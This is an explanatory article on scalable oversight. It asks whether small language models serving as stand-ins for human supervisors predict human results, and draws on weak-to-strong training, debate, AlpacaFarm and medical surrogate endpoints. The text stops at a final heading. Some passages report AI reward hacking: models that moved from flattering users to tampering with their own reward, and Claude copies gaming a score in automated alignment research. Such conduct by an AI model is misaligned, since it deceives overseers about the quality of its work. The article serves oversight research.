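# Testing whether small-model supervisors predict results with human supervisors

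## Small models in the place of human supervisors

Scalable oversight is a branch of AI safety research that studies how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In many of its experiments, a small language model takes the place of the human supervisor, and a larger model represents the more capable future system. The small model labels the training data or judges between competing arguments. Researchers then compare training techniques or oversight procedures by how good the results are despite the small model's mistakes.

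A weak supervisor is a human or model that is less capable than the model it supervises. A model stand-in is a weak model that takes the place of a human supervisor in an experiment. The practice rests on the assumption that a method that helps the stand-in would also help a person.

### Why people will be weak supervisors

Companies shape today's chatbots largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare several answers to the same request and mark the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those preferences, and the company then trains the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. RLHF depends on people being able to tell a good answer from a bad one.

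*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) gives the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of complicated code. A human reviewer could not reliably tell whether the code does what the user asked, whether it is safe to run, or whether the assistant answers questions about it honestly, so the reviewer's feedback would reward whatever looks right. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that models that learned to exploit a faulty training signal in a simple way, such as flattering the user, went on to subtler exploits, such as tampering with their own reward. In 2023, people's inability to judge a model's work was mostly a future concern, but *Trust Functions* (2026) treats it as a current one, since models now match and sometimes surpass people on complex tasks.

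It is hard to study directly how people can supervise a system that is better than they are. An experiment needs such a system and a way of knowing when the supervisors are wrong. If the system is better than everyone at a task with no clear score, nobody can check its answers. Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, raised this difficulty in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, gave better advice than some people but worse advice than others, who could therefore check it. *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), OpenAI's announcement of its paper, states that researchers cannot currently study the supervision of superhuman systems directly.

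### Sandwiching, with people and without

Cotra's way around the difficulty, called sandwiching, was to pick tasks where the model's ability lies between that of two groups of people. For example, expert engineers first train a model to solve short programming puzzles, which shows what the model can do under good supervision. People who cannot code then try to bring the model to the same standard with a procedure of their own. They may split a puzzle into pieces small enough to check, or use other models to explain technical terms, but they may not use the experts' knowledge. Cotra agreed with a commenter that the training process should exclude all data from the experts, because there would be no experts to draw on with a truly superhuman system.

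Researchers often replace the expert group with a fixed answer key, as Samuel Bowman and colleagues did in a 2022 version with human participants. The non-experts are harder to replace. Cotra's essay suggested that a project without humans probably did not count as this kind of work.

A 2022 proposal called artificial sandwiching replaced the human non-experts with deliberately weakened language models to save time. In a human study, researchers have to design a procedure that lets non-experts oversee a model on a task they cannot do, then pilot it, often through many rounds. Each question takes a participant at least tens of minutes of hard thinking, and a reliable average needs many questions. Setting up a study large enough for clear results usually takes several weeks. With a weakened model in place of the non-expert, researchers can test a new idea in the few hours it takes to run a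 large model. They can also use a slightly wider range of tasks, since any task that some weakened model cannot do is suitable.

The proposal included two sample experiments. In one, a small dialogue model judges a debate between two more capable models over exam questions. In the other, a model that can read only short passages answers a question about a long text by questioning a model that can read long passages.

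Its author had doubts, mainly about motive. A person and an AI system may have different goals, and oversight exists partly to catch the cases where they do. A small and a large version of the same chatbot may differ only in ability. If so, the small one can do best by letting the large one do the task and accepting its answer, and researchers learn nothing about oversight from an experiment in which blind trust is optimal. The experimenter therefore has to create the conflict, for instance by ordering one debater to defend a wrong answer, and this suits adversarial procedures much better than cooperative ones. The substitution also gives researchers no practice with real participants, or with the particular ways in which people and models misunderstand each other. The proposal treated artificial sandwiching as a quick first screen and kept the human version as the priority. It left open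 which experiments would still work with a small model in place of the human.

### The weak-to-strong set-up

A year later, Burns and colleagues replaced the human supervisor with a small model and studied what a large model learns from the small model's flawed labels. This is the best-known use of a model as a stand-in for a human supervisor. For any task with a dataset and a score, the procedure has three steps.

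1. Train a small model on correct labels from one half of the data. This is the weak supervisor, and its score on test questions is the weak performance. It then labels the other half of the data, mistakes included.
2. Train a large model on those labels. This is the strong student, and its score is the weak-to-strong performance.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its score, the strong ceiling performance, estimates what the large model can do under perfect supervision.

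One might expect the student to end up as a faithful copy of its teacher, errors and all, since that is literally what the training asks for. The hope is that a large model already has the relevant knowledge from its earlier training on vast amounts of text, so that rough labels are enough to point it to the task. When a strong student outperforms the weak supervisor whose labels trained it, Burns and colleagues call the result weak-to-strong generalization. They measure it by the performance gap recovered:

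PGR = (weak-to-strong performance − weak performance) ÷ (strong ceiling performance − weak performance)

A PGR of 0 means that the student does no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means that the student does as well as it would have if trained on correct labels.

In one of their smaller experiments, the supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 that correctly named the object in 56.6% of test photographs. The student was a much better vision model that had never seen a labelled image. It reached 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when trained on correct labels, so it gained 7.6 of a possible 18.3 points over AlexNet, a PGR of about 0.415. A smaller student reached only 60.7% with AlexNet's labels, but its PGR was higher, at 0.578, because it reached only 63.7% with correct labels. PGR measures how much of a model's ability the supervision draws out, so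 a higher PGR doesn't mean that a model is better.

The main results are from December 2023 and concern models from the GPT-4 family, so they are now dated. On 22 language tasks, a GPT-4 student with a GPT-2-level supervisor (GPT-2 is OpenAI's 2019 model) typically recovered about half of the gap. On the task closest to real alignment work, training a reward model for ChatGPT, plain training on the weak supervisor's labels recovered only about a tenth.

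Some methods did much better than plain training. The most successful on the language tasks was a confidence loss, which reinforces the student's confident answers even when they differ from the supervisor's labels. At each step, the training target is a weighted average of the weak label and the student's own answer, with the student's answer first rounded to 0 (false) or 1 (true). Suppose the weak supervisor gives a statement a 30% chance of being true, the student gives it a high chance, and the student's answer has a weight of 0.75, the highest that Burns and colleagues used. The target becomes 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or about 0.83, so the student learns to answer "true" even though the weak label favours "false". With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this method raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. A different method, which passes the labels up through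 a chain of increasingly large models, worked well on chess puzzles but helped little elsewhere, and no method was best on every task.

The set-up has since become standard. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) describes the weak model as simulating human supervision. By 2026, AI models could also search for methods without people. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two human researchers spent seven days on four promising methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 with a pair of small open models. Copies of Anthropic's model Claude then worked on the same problem for five more days, at a cost of about $18,000, and reached 0.97. Anthropic also found the copies gaming the score in ways its researchers had not foreseen, and according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the improvement vanished in production. Anyone with a modest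 budget can now raise PGR with a model supervisor, which makes it more pressing to know what a high PGR in that setting implies about results with human supervisors.

### The check that Burns and colleagues proposed

Burns and colleagues acknowledged weaknesses in their analogy, the most important here being that a small model's mistakes may differ in kind from a person's. Large models learn from vast amounts of human writing, so a future system will probably be very good at predicting what a human supervisor would say, including the mistakes. Large models aren't trained to predict small models' mistakes in this way, and in the experiments, larger students copied their supervisors' errors less than smaller students did. A student with a human supervisor might imitate its supervisor much more easily, and would then learn the supervisor's errors along with the task.

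One extreme test made the weak supervisor's answers trivial to copy by adding a sentence to every question that stated the supervisor's answer. Under plain training, average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002. With the confidence loss, it fell from around 0.8 to 0.046, although the loss still helped on several individual tasks. The supervisor's accuracy had not changed, only how easy its answers were to copy. In another test, sets of labels had identical error rates but different patterns of error, and PGR again varied widely. Matching a small model to human supervisors on accuracy alone is therefore not enough to predict results with those supervisors.

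A second problem is that the student's training text already contains good human answers to many of the test tasks, which may make its knowledge easier to draw out than knowledge no human has written down. Using human supervisors would not fix this, but it would directly address the first problem. Burns and colleagues proposed, but did not run, a test of whether the results are "qualitatively similar" when "3rd grade humans" (children of eight or nine) supervise the strongest models.

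### Debate and consultancy

In weak-to-strong training, the supervisor only provides labels. Other methods try to improve the supervisor's judgement before it gives a verdict, and two of them appear often in this literature.

In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question and a judge decides between them. The judge may know far less than the debaters, but each debater has a reason to expose the other's errors. The hope is that it is harder to defend a lie than the truth against a capable opponent, which would let the judge reach the right answer even when unable to work it out alone.

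In consultancy, a single AI system argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge questions it before deciding whether to accept that answer. Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, introduced it as a baseline for measuring how much the opponent in a debate contributes. The consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time, so the judge learns nothing from which answer it favours. Michael and colleagues meant this as a worst case of RLHF, in which a non-expert faces one persuasive expert of unknown reliability. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is in much the same position as the judge in a consultancy.

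Both methods were designed for human judges, but much of the evidence about them comes from studies that use models as judges. Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, used weaker language models as judges to cut costs and iterate faster. Their study covered nine tasks and took about five million model calls, a scale that no study with human judges could approach. They left a comparison with human judges for future work. They had doubts about the model judges because ordinary training teaches models to answer questions, and weighing up a debate may be unfamiliar to them.

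The team's August 2024 overview, *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, says more bluntly that the debaters' arguments seemed quite good but the models were not very good at judging them. The team was therefore training its model judges to be better proxies for human judges. When asked about this plan, one of the researchers said the model judges were mainly meant to speed up the research, and that the team imagined using human judges to align models in practice. The researcher said models might conceivably take over that role too, but wanted to see significantly more validation of them first. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, reported that most of the team's oversight effort was going into debate experiments it had not yet published.

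Validating small models as stand-ins for human supervisors requires comparing results from both. The comparison should test whether the methods that help a small-model supervisor also help a non-expert human, and whether the method that works best with the model also works best with the human.

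## What it means for a stand-in to predict the human result

The most direct way to compare the two kinds of supervisor is a matched experiment. Researchers run the same methods on the same tasks twice, once with people as supervisors (the human arm) and once with a small model (the model arm). A method here is any training technique or oversight procedure, such as the confidence loss or debate. A method's gain is its result minus that of a baseline, such as plain training, with the same kind of supervisor.

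Someone who says that a stand-in "predicts" the human result could mean any of five things:

- Label agreement: the model and the people give the same labels to the same questions.
- Error agreement: they make the same kinds of mistake, though not necessarily on the same questions.
- Sign agreement: a method that helps in the model arm also helps in the human arm, and a method that does harm in one does harm in the other.
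- Rank agreement: the methods come in the same order, from best to worst, in both arms.
- Transfer: a method or model that researchers developed against the stand-in goes on to help people.

Outside a few special cases, none of these guarantees another.

### Labels and errors

Two supervisors can be equally accurate and still often disagree. Suppose a model and a person each answer 70% of a set of yes/no questions correctly. They agree on every question if they miss the same ones, on 58% if their mistakes are independent (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), and on 40% if they never miss the same question.

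Low label agreement may not matter for training. Burns and colleagues took correct labels and flipped some at random until they were only as accurate as a weak model's. A student trained on them became much more accurate than the labels, because random mistakes have no pattern to learn. Two supervisors with random mistakes would therefore train about equally good students, even if they agreed on only 58% of questions. By contrast, when a student could reproduce its supervisor's answers exactly, it copied many of the mistakes and hardly improved on the labels, although they were as accurate as the randomly flipped ones.

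Fairly high label agreement can also hide a difference that does matter. Suppose a model and a person both label 90% of questions correctly, but the model's mistakes are random and the person's are all on the longest questions. They agree on about 82% of labels. A student trained on the model's labels can average out the mistakes, while one trained on the person's labels can learn to get long questions wrong. When Burns and colleagues flipped the labels of the longest questions, their students learned those mistakes much faster than they learned a weak model's mistakes.

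People and models probably share more kinds of mistake on some tasks than on others. Burns and colleagues asked GPT-4 which questions were harder, then compared its ranking with human difficulty ratings and with small models' confidence. The three measures matched better on mathematics problems than on some language tasks. GPT-4 tended to rate long questions as hard, although the extra context may make them easier for a small model.

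### Gains, rankings and transfer

A method can change what a supervisor does, so agreement between a model and people without the method does not show whether the method will help the people. In an invented example, a model and a group of people judge the same 60% of questions correctly without help, and their labels agree on every question. With debate, the model improves to 70% and the people fall to 55%, because fluent arguments for wrong answers persuade them. If the people miss every question that the model misses, plus some others, the two still agree on 85% of questions, even though debate has helped the model and harmed the people.

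A method's gain can also shrink almost to nothing while the labels stay the same. This happened to the confidence loss when Burns and colleagues wrote the supervisor's answer into each question. A researcher deciding whether a method is worth using needs to know how much it helps, as well as whether it helps.

Conversely, a method may help with both small-model and human supervisors even if they make different mistakes. On the ChatGPT reward-modelling task, Burns and colleagues first trained the student on the text of the chatbot's answers, without showing it which answers people preferred. This raised PGR by 10 to 20 percentage points. The extra step doesn't use the supervisor's labels, so it could plausibly help with either kind of supervisor.

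Rank agreement is stricter than sign agreement if the baseline is one of the ranked methods, because a perfect match in order then puts the same methods above the baseline with both kinds of supervisor. If researchers rank only the new methods, the order can match perfectly even though every one of them beats the baseline with a model supervisor and loses to it with people.

Transfer is a separate matter from rank agreement because researchers develop a method by trying many variants and keeping those that score well with the stand-in. They therefore tend to end up with variants that suit the stand-in's particular weaknesses. A debater trained against a model judge, for instance, may learn phrases that sway that judge but don't persuade people. Rank agreement among a few methods chosen in advance is thus weak evidence about how a method found through such a search will perform with people.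 Transfer can also succeed where rank agreement fails, since a method can help people without being the best one available to them.

A researcher choosing among methods needs rank agreement, especially among the top methods. Someone testing a single method just to see whether it helps needs only sign agreement and a rough estimate of the gain. A company that trains its models against a small-model judge needs transfer. Label agreement and error agreement can help explain why a ranking holds or fails, but researchers still need to compare the rankings directly, as Yann Dubois and colleagues did for AlpacaFarm, their simulator of human annotators.

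### Measuring rank agreement and the cost of a wrong choice

PGR usually gives a fair ranking within one arm. All the methods there share the same supervisor and normally the same ceiling, so the method with the higher PGR also has the more accurate student. (The exception is a method that raises the ceiling too, as the extra training on chatbot text did. Burns and colleagues measured its PGR against the raised ceiling.)

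PGR is harder to compare across arms. Suppose people label 70% of questions correctly, a small model labels 60% correctly, and the ceiling is 90%. A student that reaches 80% has a PGR of 0.5 in the human arm and 0.67 in the model arm, even though it is equally accurate in both. Ranking the methods within each arm avoids this problem, which is one reason to compare rankings rather than raw scores.

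The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation. With no ties, the formula is:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of methods and d is the difference between a method's ranks in the two arms. The result is 1 if the orders are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

Kendall's τ measures how often the two arms agree on which method in a pair does better. With no ties, τ is the number of pairs on which the arms agree minus the number on which they disagree, divided by the total number of pairs. It also runs from −1 to 1, and a τ of 0.5 means that the arms agree on three pairs out of four.

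Suppose a researcher tests four methods, A to D. In the model arm their PGRs are 0.20, 0.35, 0.50 and 0.60, so D is best. In the human arm they are 0.10, 0.30, 0.45 and 0.15, so C is best and D comes third. A has the same rank in both arms, B and C each move by one place, and D moves by two. The squared rank differences sum to 6, so Spearman's correlation is 1 − 36 ÷ 60, or 0.4. Four of the six pairs of methods are in the same order in both arms, so Kendall's τ is (4 − 2) ÷ 6, or about 0.33.

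The researcher's loss from trusting the model arm is the best result in the human arm minus the human-arm result of the method that won in the model arm. Neither coefficient measures this loss. Here the researcher picks D and gets a PGR of 0.15 with human supervisors, when C would have given 0.45, so the loss is 0.30. Picking a method at random would have given 0.25 on average, which is better than D's result even though the rank correlation is positive.

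Sign agreement does not reveal this, because with A as the baseline, B, C and D all have positive gains in both arms. D helps people, but only by 0.05, whereas C would have helped by 0.35.

The table sets this example beside three other possible human arms.

| | Model arm | Human arm: worked example | Human arm: every value halved | Human arm: top two swapped | Human arm: bottom two swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
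| Method A | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Method B | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.175 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Method C | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Method D | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Spearman's ρ | | 0.4 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Kendall's τ | | 0.33 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Cost of choosing D | | 0.30 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |

If every value halves with human supervisors, the model arm badly overestimates how well each method works with people. Its average error is 0.21, compared with 0.16 in the worked example. But the methods stay in the same order, so D is still the best choice. A stand-in that exaggerates every value by the same factor is still a good guide to which method to pick.

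If only the top two swap, Spearman's correlation is 0.8, but the researcher still picks the wrong winner. The loss in performance is small here because C and D are close, but it would be larger if they were further apart. If only the bottom two swap, both coefficients are the same as before, and the researcher picks the right method. A matched experiment should therefore report how far the chosen method falls short of the best one, as well as the rank correlation. With so few methods, the rank correlation means little anyway.

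The loss also depends on how the researcher uses the model arm. In the worked example, a researcher who took the top two methods from the model arm and tested both with people would have found C and lost nothing.

### The precedent in medicine

Medical researchers have faced this problem for decades. It can take years to learn whether a drug prevents deaths, so many trials measure something that can be observed sooner, such as cholesterol or tumour size. A measurement that replaces the outcome patients care about is called a surrogate endpoint. In AI supervision, the method corresponds to the drug. The gain in the model arm corresponds to the drug's effect on the surrogate, and the gain in the human arm corresponds to its effect on patients' health or survival.

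The best-known warning is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST. Heart-attack survivors whose hearts produce many extra beats are at higher risk of sudden death. Some drugs suppress those beats, so it seemed reasonable that they would save lives. CAST tested this in patients with at least six extra beats an hour and few or no symptoms, and had recruited 2,309 by March 1989. Doctors first looked for a drug that suppressed each patient's extra beats, and found one for 1,727. The trial randomly assigned only those patients to receive either that drug or a placebo, so the surrogate, extra beats, had already responded to treatment in everyone it compared.

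After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, had died, against 22 of the 725 on placebo. According to *Preliminary report* (1989), the risk of death was 2.5 times as high on the drugs. The drugs were meant to prevent non-fatal cardiac arrests and deaths from abnormal heart rhythm, but these were 3.6 times as frequent among patients taking them (33 against 9). The investigators stopped that part of the trial.

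*Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991) reports a final count of 63 deaths among 755 patients on the two drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo. Milder problems, such as fainting and heart failure, were no more common on the drugs, so tracking them would not have revealed the danger. The investigators could not explain the extra deaths.

People can also generalize too far from such a failure. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors later applied the result to patients with quite different heart conditions, without direct evidence. Similarly, a stand-in that misjudges one method on one task may still be useful for others.

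### Why a correlation is not enough

Four months before the first CAST results, the statistician Ross Prentice had proposed a strict test for surrogates in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989). The surrogate has to "capture" the whole relationship between the treatment and the true outcome. Once a doctor knows how a patient's marker has changed, knowing which treatment the patient received should add nothing to the prediction:

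P(outcome | marker, treatment) = P(outcome | marker)

Applied to supervisors, the criterion would require a method's result in the model arm to be enough to predict its result with people. The example in which every value halves passes, because dividing by two gives the human result for every method. The original example fails. B's 0.35 becomes 0.30 with people and D's 0.60 becomes 0.15, so a researcher would need to know which method produced a score before using it to predict the human result.

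A marker that correlates closely with an outcome may still fail to predict how treatment changes that outcome. Baker and Kramer's *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* (2003) shows that even if marker and outcome lie on a perfectly straight line within each treatment group, the two groups can have different lines. Suppose the risk of death, in percent, equals the marker among untreated patients and twice the marker among treated ones. If treatment lowers the average marker from 10 to 8, the average risk rises from 10% to 16%, even though a lower marker goes with a lower risk within each group.

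Something close to this happened in a trial with kidney patients, which the biostatistician Thomas Fleming described in a talk printed in the Institute of Medicine's *Perspectives on Biomarker and Surrogate Endpoint Evaluation* (2011). The marker was hematocrit, the share of blood made up of red cells. At both the standard and the high dose of a drug, patients whose hematocrit was 10 points higher had a 30% lower risk of death. The high dose raised hematocrit by nearly 10 points, so researchers would have expected at least 25% fewer deaths, but the death rate went up by 30%.

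Within each group, patients with a better marker did better, but to judge a drug, researchers need to know whether drugs that improve the marker more also save more lives. To find out, they collect many trials and plot each one as a single point, with the drug's effect on the marker along one axis and its effect on the outcome along the other. *Informed decision‐making* (Weir and Taylor, 2022) describes one measure of the relationship across individual patients and another across whole trials. Britain's health-technology assessor, NICE, does not accept the patient-level relationship as sufficient by itself.

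The same distinction applies to supervisors, with questions corresponding to patients and methods to drugs. A study may show that people and a small model find the same questions hard, but this relationship across questions doesn't establish whether the methods that help the model most also help people most. A study that compares only three methods has only three data points for testing that, even if it includes thousands of questions.

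Weir and Taylor rank the evidence for surrogates in a way that fits stand-ins well. The weakest evidence is a plausible mechanism. The usual argument for small-model supervisors is of this type, since it holds that they are weaker than the student, as people will be weaker than future systems. An observed correlation between surrogate and outcome is stronger evidence, and comparisons of human and model errors belong at this level. The strongest evidence comes from randomised trials that measure a treatment's effect on both surrogate and outcome. For supervisors, the equivalent is matched experiments with humans and small models.

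With enough trials, statisticians can also estimate the surrogate threshold effect, the smallest improvement in the marker that lets them infer any benefit to patients. A similar figure for stand-ins would be the smallest gain in the model arm that justifies expecting a gain with people, and it may well be above zero. Weir and Taylor cite a comparison of 185 trials in which treatment effects were on average 28% to 48% larger in trials with surrogate endpoints than in trials that measured the final outcome.

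Surrogates can also hide a benefit. Fleming described a trial of gamma-interferon in children with a rare immune disease. The researchers had considered judging the drug by how well the children's cells killed bacteria. That measure did not change, but the drug cut serious infections by 70%. A laboratory that screens methods with a small model could likewise discard one that would have helped people, and it would find out only by also trying some of the rejected methods on people.

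Some surrogates do predict the final outcome well. In a pooled analysis of 18 colon-cancer trials, treatments improved survival in proportion to how much they delayed or prevented the cancer's return. Fleming pointed out that the cancer's return is so close to the final outcome that measuring it instead saves little. Likewise, a stand-in may be most reliable when it is so much like a human supervisor that it is no longer quick and cheap.

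Even a surrogate with a good record may fail for a new kind of treatment. With statins, the drop in cholesterol was a good guide to how well the drugs prevented heart attacks. Torcetrapib, which acts differently, also improved patients' cholesterol when they took it with a statin, but it increased deaths, heart attacks and strokes. Fleming said that ideally he would validate each marker separately for each class of drug. For model stand-ins, that would mean separate matched experiments for training losses, debate, and methods found by automated search.

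## Ranking training methods with simulated and with real annotators

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) ran a test close to a matched experiment on methods that learn from people's preferences. They replaced paid annotators with prompted language models and checked whether the methods still ranked in the same order. A thousand training comparisons cost $6 with the simulated annotators, about a fiftieth of the price with human ones.

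### The AlpacaFarm experiment

All the methods started from the same baseline model, a version of LLaMA 7B (a small open model from Meta) fine-tuned on 10,000 instructions with example answers. The baseline wrote two answers to each of 10,000 new instructions, and annotators marked the better one. The annotators were crowdworkers in the human arm and OpenAI's models in the model arm.

Four methods have results from both arms:

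- Best-of-n sampling trains a reward model on the annotators' labels. The baseline model then writes n answers to each question, here 1,024, and the user gets the one with the highest reward.
- Expert iteration fine-tunes the baseline model on answers that best-of-n sampling has picked out.
- Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm common in RLHF, adjusts the model to earn more reward, with a penalty for drifting too far from the baseline.
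- Binary FeedME has no reward model. It fine-tunes on the preferred answer from each pair.

Annotators scored each finished model by comparing its answers to 805 instructions with those of Davinci003, an older OpenAI model. The win-rate is the percentage of comparisons that the model won. People did this scoring in the human arm, while simulated annotators provided both the training labels and the scores in the model arm.

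| System | Uses the annotators' labels | Win-rate, simulated annotators (%) | Win-rate, people (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | no | 79.0 | 69.8 |
| ChatGPT | no | 61.4 | 52.9 |
| PPO | yes | 46.8 | 55.1 |
| Best-of-1,024 | yes | 45.0 | 50.7 |
| Expert iteration | yes | 41.9 | 45.7 |
| Fine-tuning on 52,000 examples | no | 39.2 | 40.7 |
| Fine-tuning on 10,000 examples (baseline) | no | 36.7 | 44.3 |
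| Binary FeedME | yes | 36.6 | 37.9 |
| Davinci001 | no | 24.4 | 32.5 |
| LLaMA 7B without fine-tuning | no | 11.3 | 6.5 |

Dubois and colleagues report a Spearman correlation of 0.98 between the simulated and human rankings of eleven systems, and the ten systems in the table give the same value. The rankings differ only in the order of two adjacent pairs. People ranked PPO above ChatGPT and the baseline above the model trained on 52,000 examples, while the simulator reversed both pairs.

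### What the 0.98 rests on

The team did not train four of the ten systems (GPT-4, ChatGPT, Davinci001 and the original LLaMA). For these four, the comparison only shows whether simulated annotators and people grade the same models similarly. Such agreement is fairly easy to get when the models range from GPT-4 to one that can barely follow instructions. Without these four, Spearman's correlation is 0.94 and R² is 0.83, so a straight line fitted to the simulated win-rates accounts for 83% of the variation in the human win-rates.

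Two of the remaining six systems learned only from example answers, so their training was identical in both arms. The other four used the annotators' labels and ranked in the same order in both arms, which would happen by chance one time in 24.

The two arms agree less closely on the gains over the baseline than on the order of the methods. PPO gained 10.1 points in the model arm and 10.8 in the human arm, and best-of-1,024 gained 8.3 and 6.4. Expert iteration gained 5.2 points in the model arm but only 1.4 in the human arm, which is within the margin of error. Binary FeedME made no difference in the model arm (−0.1) but lowered the win-rate by 6.4 points in the human arm. Each win-rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so that loss is probably real, and a researcher with only the simulator would have missed it.

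Three more methods have no results from human annotators. One of them, direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on preferences without a separate reward model, tied with PPO for first place among the trained methods in the simulator. The team did not test the other two on people because they had done badly during development, so the experiment could not show whether rejecting them was a mistake.

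The best settings also differed. PPO's penalty for drifting from the baseline worked best with a weight of 0.002 on simulated labels and 0.02 on human labels. The simulator was therefore more reliable for choosing a method than for tuning its settings.

Some of the agreement may come from both kinds of annotator preferring long answers. People chose the longer answer 62% of the time and the simulated annotators 64%, and best-of-16 sampling doubled the average length from 278 to 570 characters. A method that makes answers longer will do well with both kinds of annotator, whether or not the answers are better. Unlike people, the simulated annotators also favoured text from their own model, which may be why ChatGPT, one of the models behind them, did better with them than with people.

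### Similar labels, different training

Dubois and colleagues' first simulator was GPT-4 with a single prompt. It agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 65% of pairs, and a fourth person agreed with that majority on 66%, so GPT-4 was about as good as another person by the usual standard of label agreement. They also report 65% for the larger pool of annotators described below, and 68% for their best single GPT-4 prompt.

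Nevertheless, training on human labels led to over-optimization, while the win-rate kept rising with labels from the single GPT-4 annotator. Over-optimization happens when a method optimizes so hard for reward, with more PPO steps or more samples to choose from, that it starts to exploit the reward model's mistakes. The answers improve at first, then get worse while the reward keeps rising.

The ranking of the methods also changed. Best-of-1,024 looked much better than PPO with GPT-4's labels, but PPO was better with human labels. A researcher who relied on this simulator would have chosen the wrong method and optimized too far.

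Dubois and colleagues then built a less consistent simulator from thirteen annotators, five based on GPT-4, four on ChatGPT and four on Davinci003, with different prompts and examples. For training, they also flipped 25% of the labels at random. If the pool agreed with people on 65% of pairs before the flips, it would agree on only 57.5% afterwards (0.65 × 0.75 + 0.35 × 0.25). Yet this simulator reproduced the rise and fall in win-rate, and the 0.98 figure comes from it.

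This is probably because people are inconsistent. A single human label differed from the majority of three others 35% of the time, compared with 10% for the lone GPT-4 annotator and 43% for the pool with flipped labels. A reward model can easily learn the preferences of a very consistent annotator, which leaves few mistakes to exploit.

The over-optimization came mostly from the flipped labels. Thirteen simulated annotators without flips did not produce it, while a single GPT-4 annotator with flips apparently did. The team tried flip rates of 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35%, and chose 25% because it was the lowest rate at which over-optimization appeared. Because the team adjusted the simulator until over-optimization appeared, the simulator did not predict it independently.

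*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li et al., 2024) found a similar gap between agreement with labels and results after training. The researchers trained language models with different reward models and had the public vote on the results in Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous models. RewardBench, an earlier test, scores a reward model by how often it picks the better of two prepared answers. Among the top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce language models that did worse in the public vote.

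The noisy pool of simulated annotators ranked methods best, but the single GPT-4 annotator produced better training data. When people judged the results, PPO trained on the noisy pool's labels had a win-rate of 43%, no better than the baseline's 44%. PPO reached 50% when trained on the single GPT-4 annotator's labels and 55% when trained on human labels.

### Strong simulators and weak ones

AlpacaFarm shows that a strong model can replace competent people when ranking a few methods for training a weaker model. It does not test weak supervision. GPT-4 and the other models behind the simulator were far more capable than LLaMA 7B, the model being trained, and Dubois and colleagues list this as an assumption that would fail for anyone building the most advanced models. The human annotators were capable supervisors too, because the instructions were everyday requests, such as help with handwriting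 or a list of skills for a LinkedIn profile, and an ordinary reader can judge the answers.

Tao and Li (2024), in *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, came closer to the weak-to-strong set-up. They trained OPT-125M, a very small model from Meta, on part of a dataset of human preferences between chatbot answers, then used it to label the rest. They trained students with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters on either these labels or the original human labels for the same pairs. The weak model's labels matched the human ones on only 60.6% of pairs, but students trained on them did as well as those trained on human labels, and sometimes better.

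This result supports only limited conclusions. Tao and Li used a single training method, DPO, so they had no ranking to compare. A large reward model and GPT-4, not people, judged the students. The weak model had also learned its preferences from human labels in the same dataset, which a stand-in for future supervisors might not be able to do.

The outcome also depended surprisingly little on the labels. Tao and Li trained one student only on pairs where the weak model's label differed from the human label. Its reward rose by 1.79 points over the untrained model, compared with 2.61 for a student trained on all the weak labels. This may be partly because the weak model's choice was often reasonable, since the large reward model scored that choice higher in 44.3% of these disagreements. It probably also helped that training began by fine-tuning the student on the chosen answers, because even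 the worse of two chatbot answers teaches an untrained model how to hold a conversation. Supervisors with 125 million, 1.3 billion and 8 billion parameters also produced about equally good students. When very different supervisors give nearly the same result, a match between human and model supervisors is weak evidence that one can replace the other.

### Testing an aid for annotators

Other methods help the annotator without changing the training algorithm. In *DxHF*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) built an interface that splits two long answers into short claims, fades the less relevant ones and draws links between similar ones. They tried the idea on simulated annotators first, then on people.

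In the simulation, a language model scored either full answers or separate claims, and a formula turned the scores into choices with an adjustable amount of randomness. The version with all three features was the most accurate at every level of randomness, and the version without links came second. Splitting the text helped most clearly when the annotators' choices were very random.

In the main study, 160 people compared answers with and without the interface. With it, their agreement with the dataset's human labels rose from 61.6% to 66.3%. The gain was larger, 6.4 points, when the researchers left out people who were fully certain of their answers. The simulation correctly predicted that the interface would help and was broadly right about whom it would help most, although a person's stated certainty is not the same as randomness in a formula. The simulation did not predict that the interface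 would add an average of 18 seconds to each comparison.

It is much less clear that the simulation ranked the versions correctly. In a follow-up with 36 people, the full interface scored 66.7%, the version without links 65.7% and the version without fading 63%. The first two came in the same order as in the simulation, but each person made only three comparisons with each version, so the difference between them is one answer out of 108. The simulation had not included the third version, which had links but no fading.

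### High correlations with different winners

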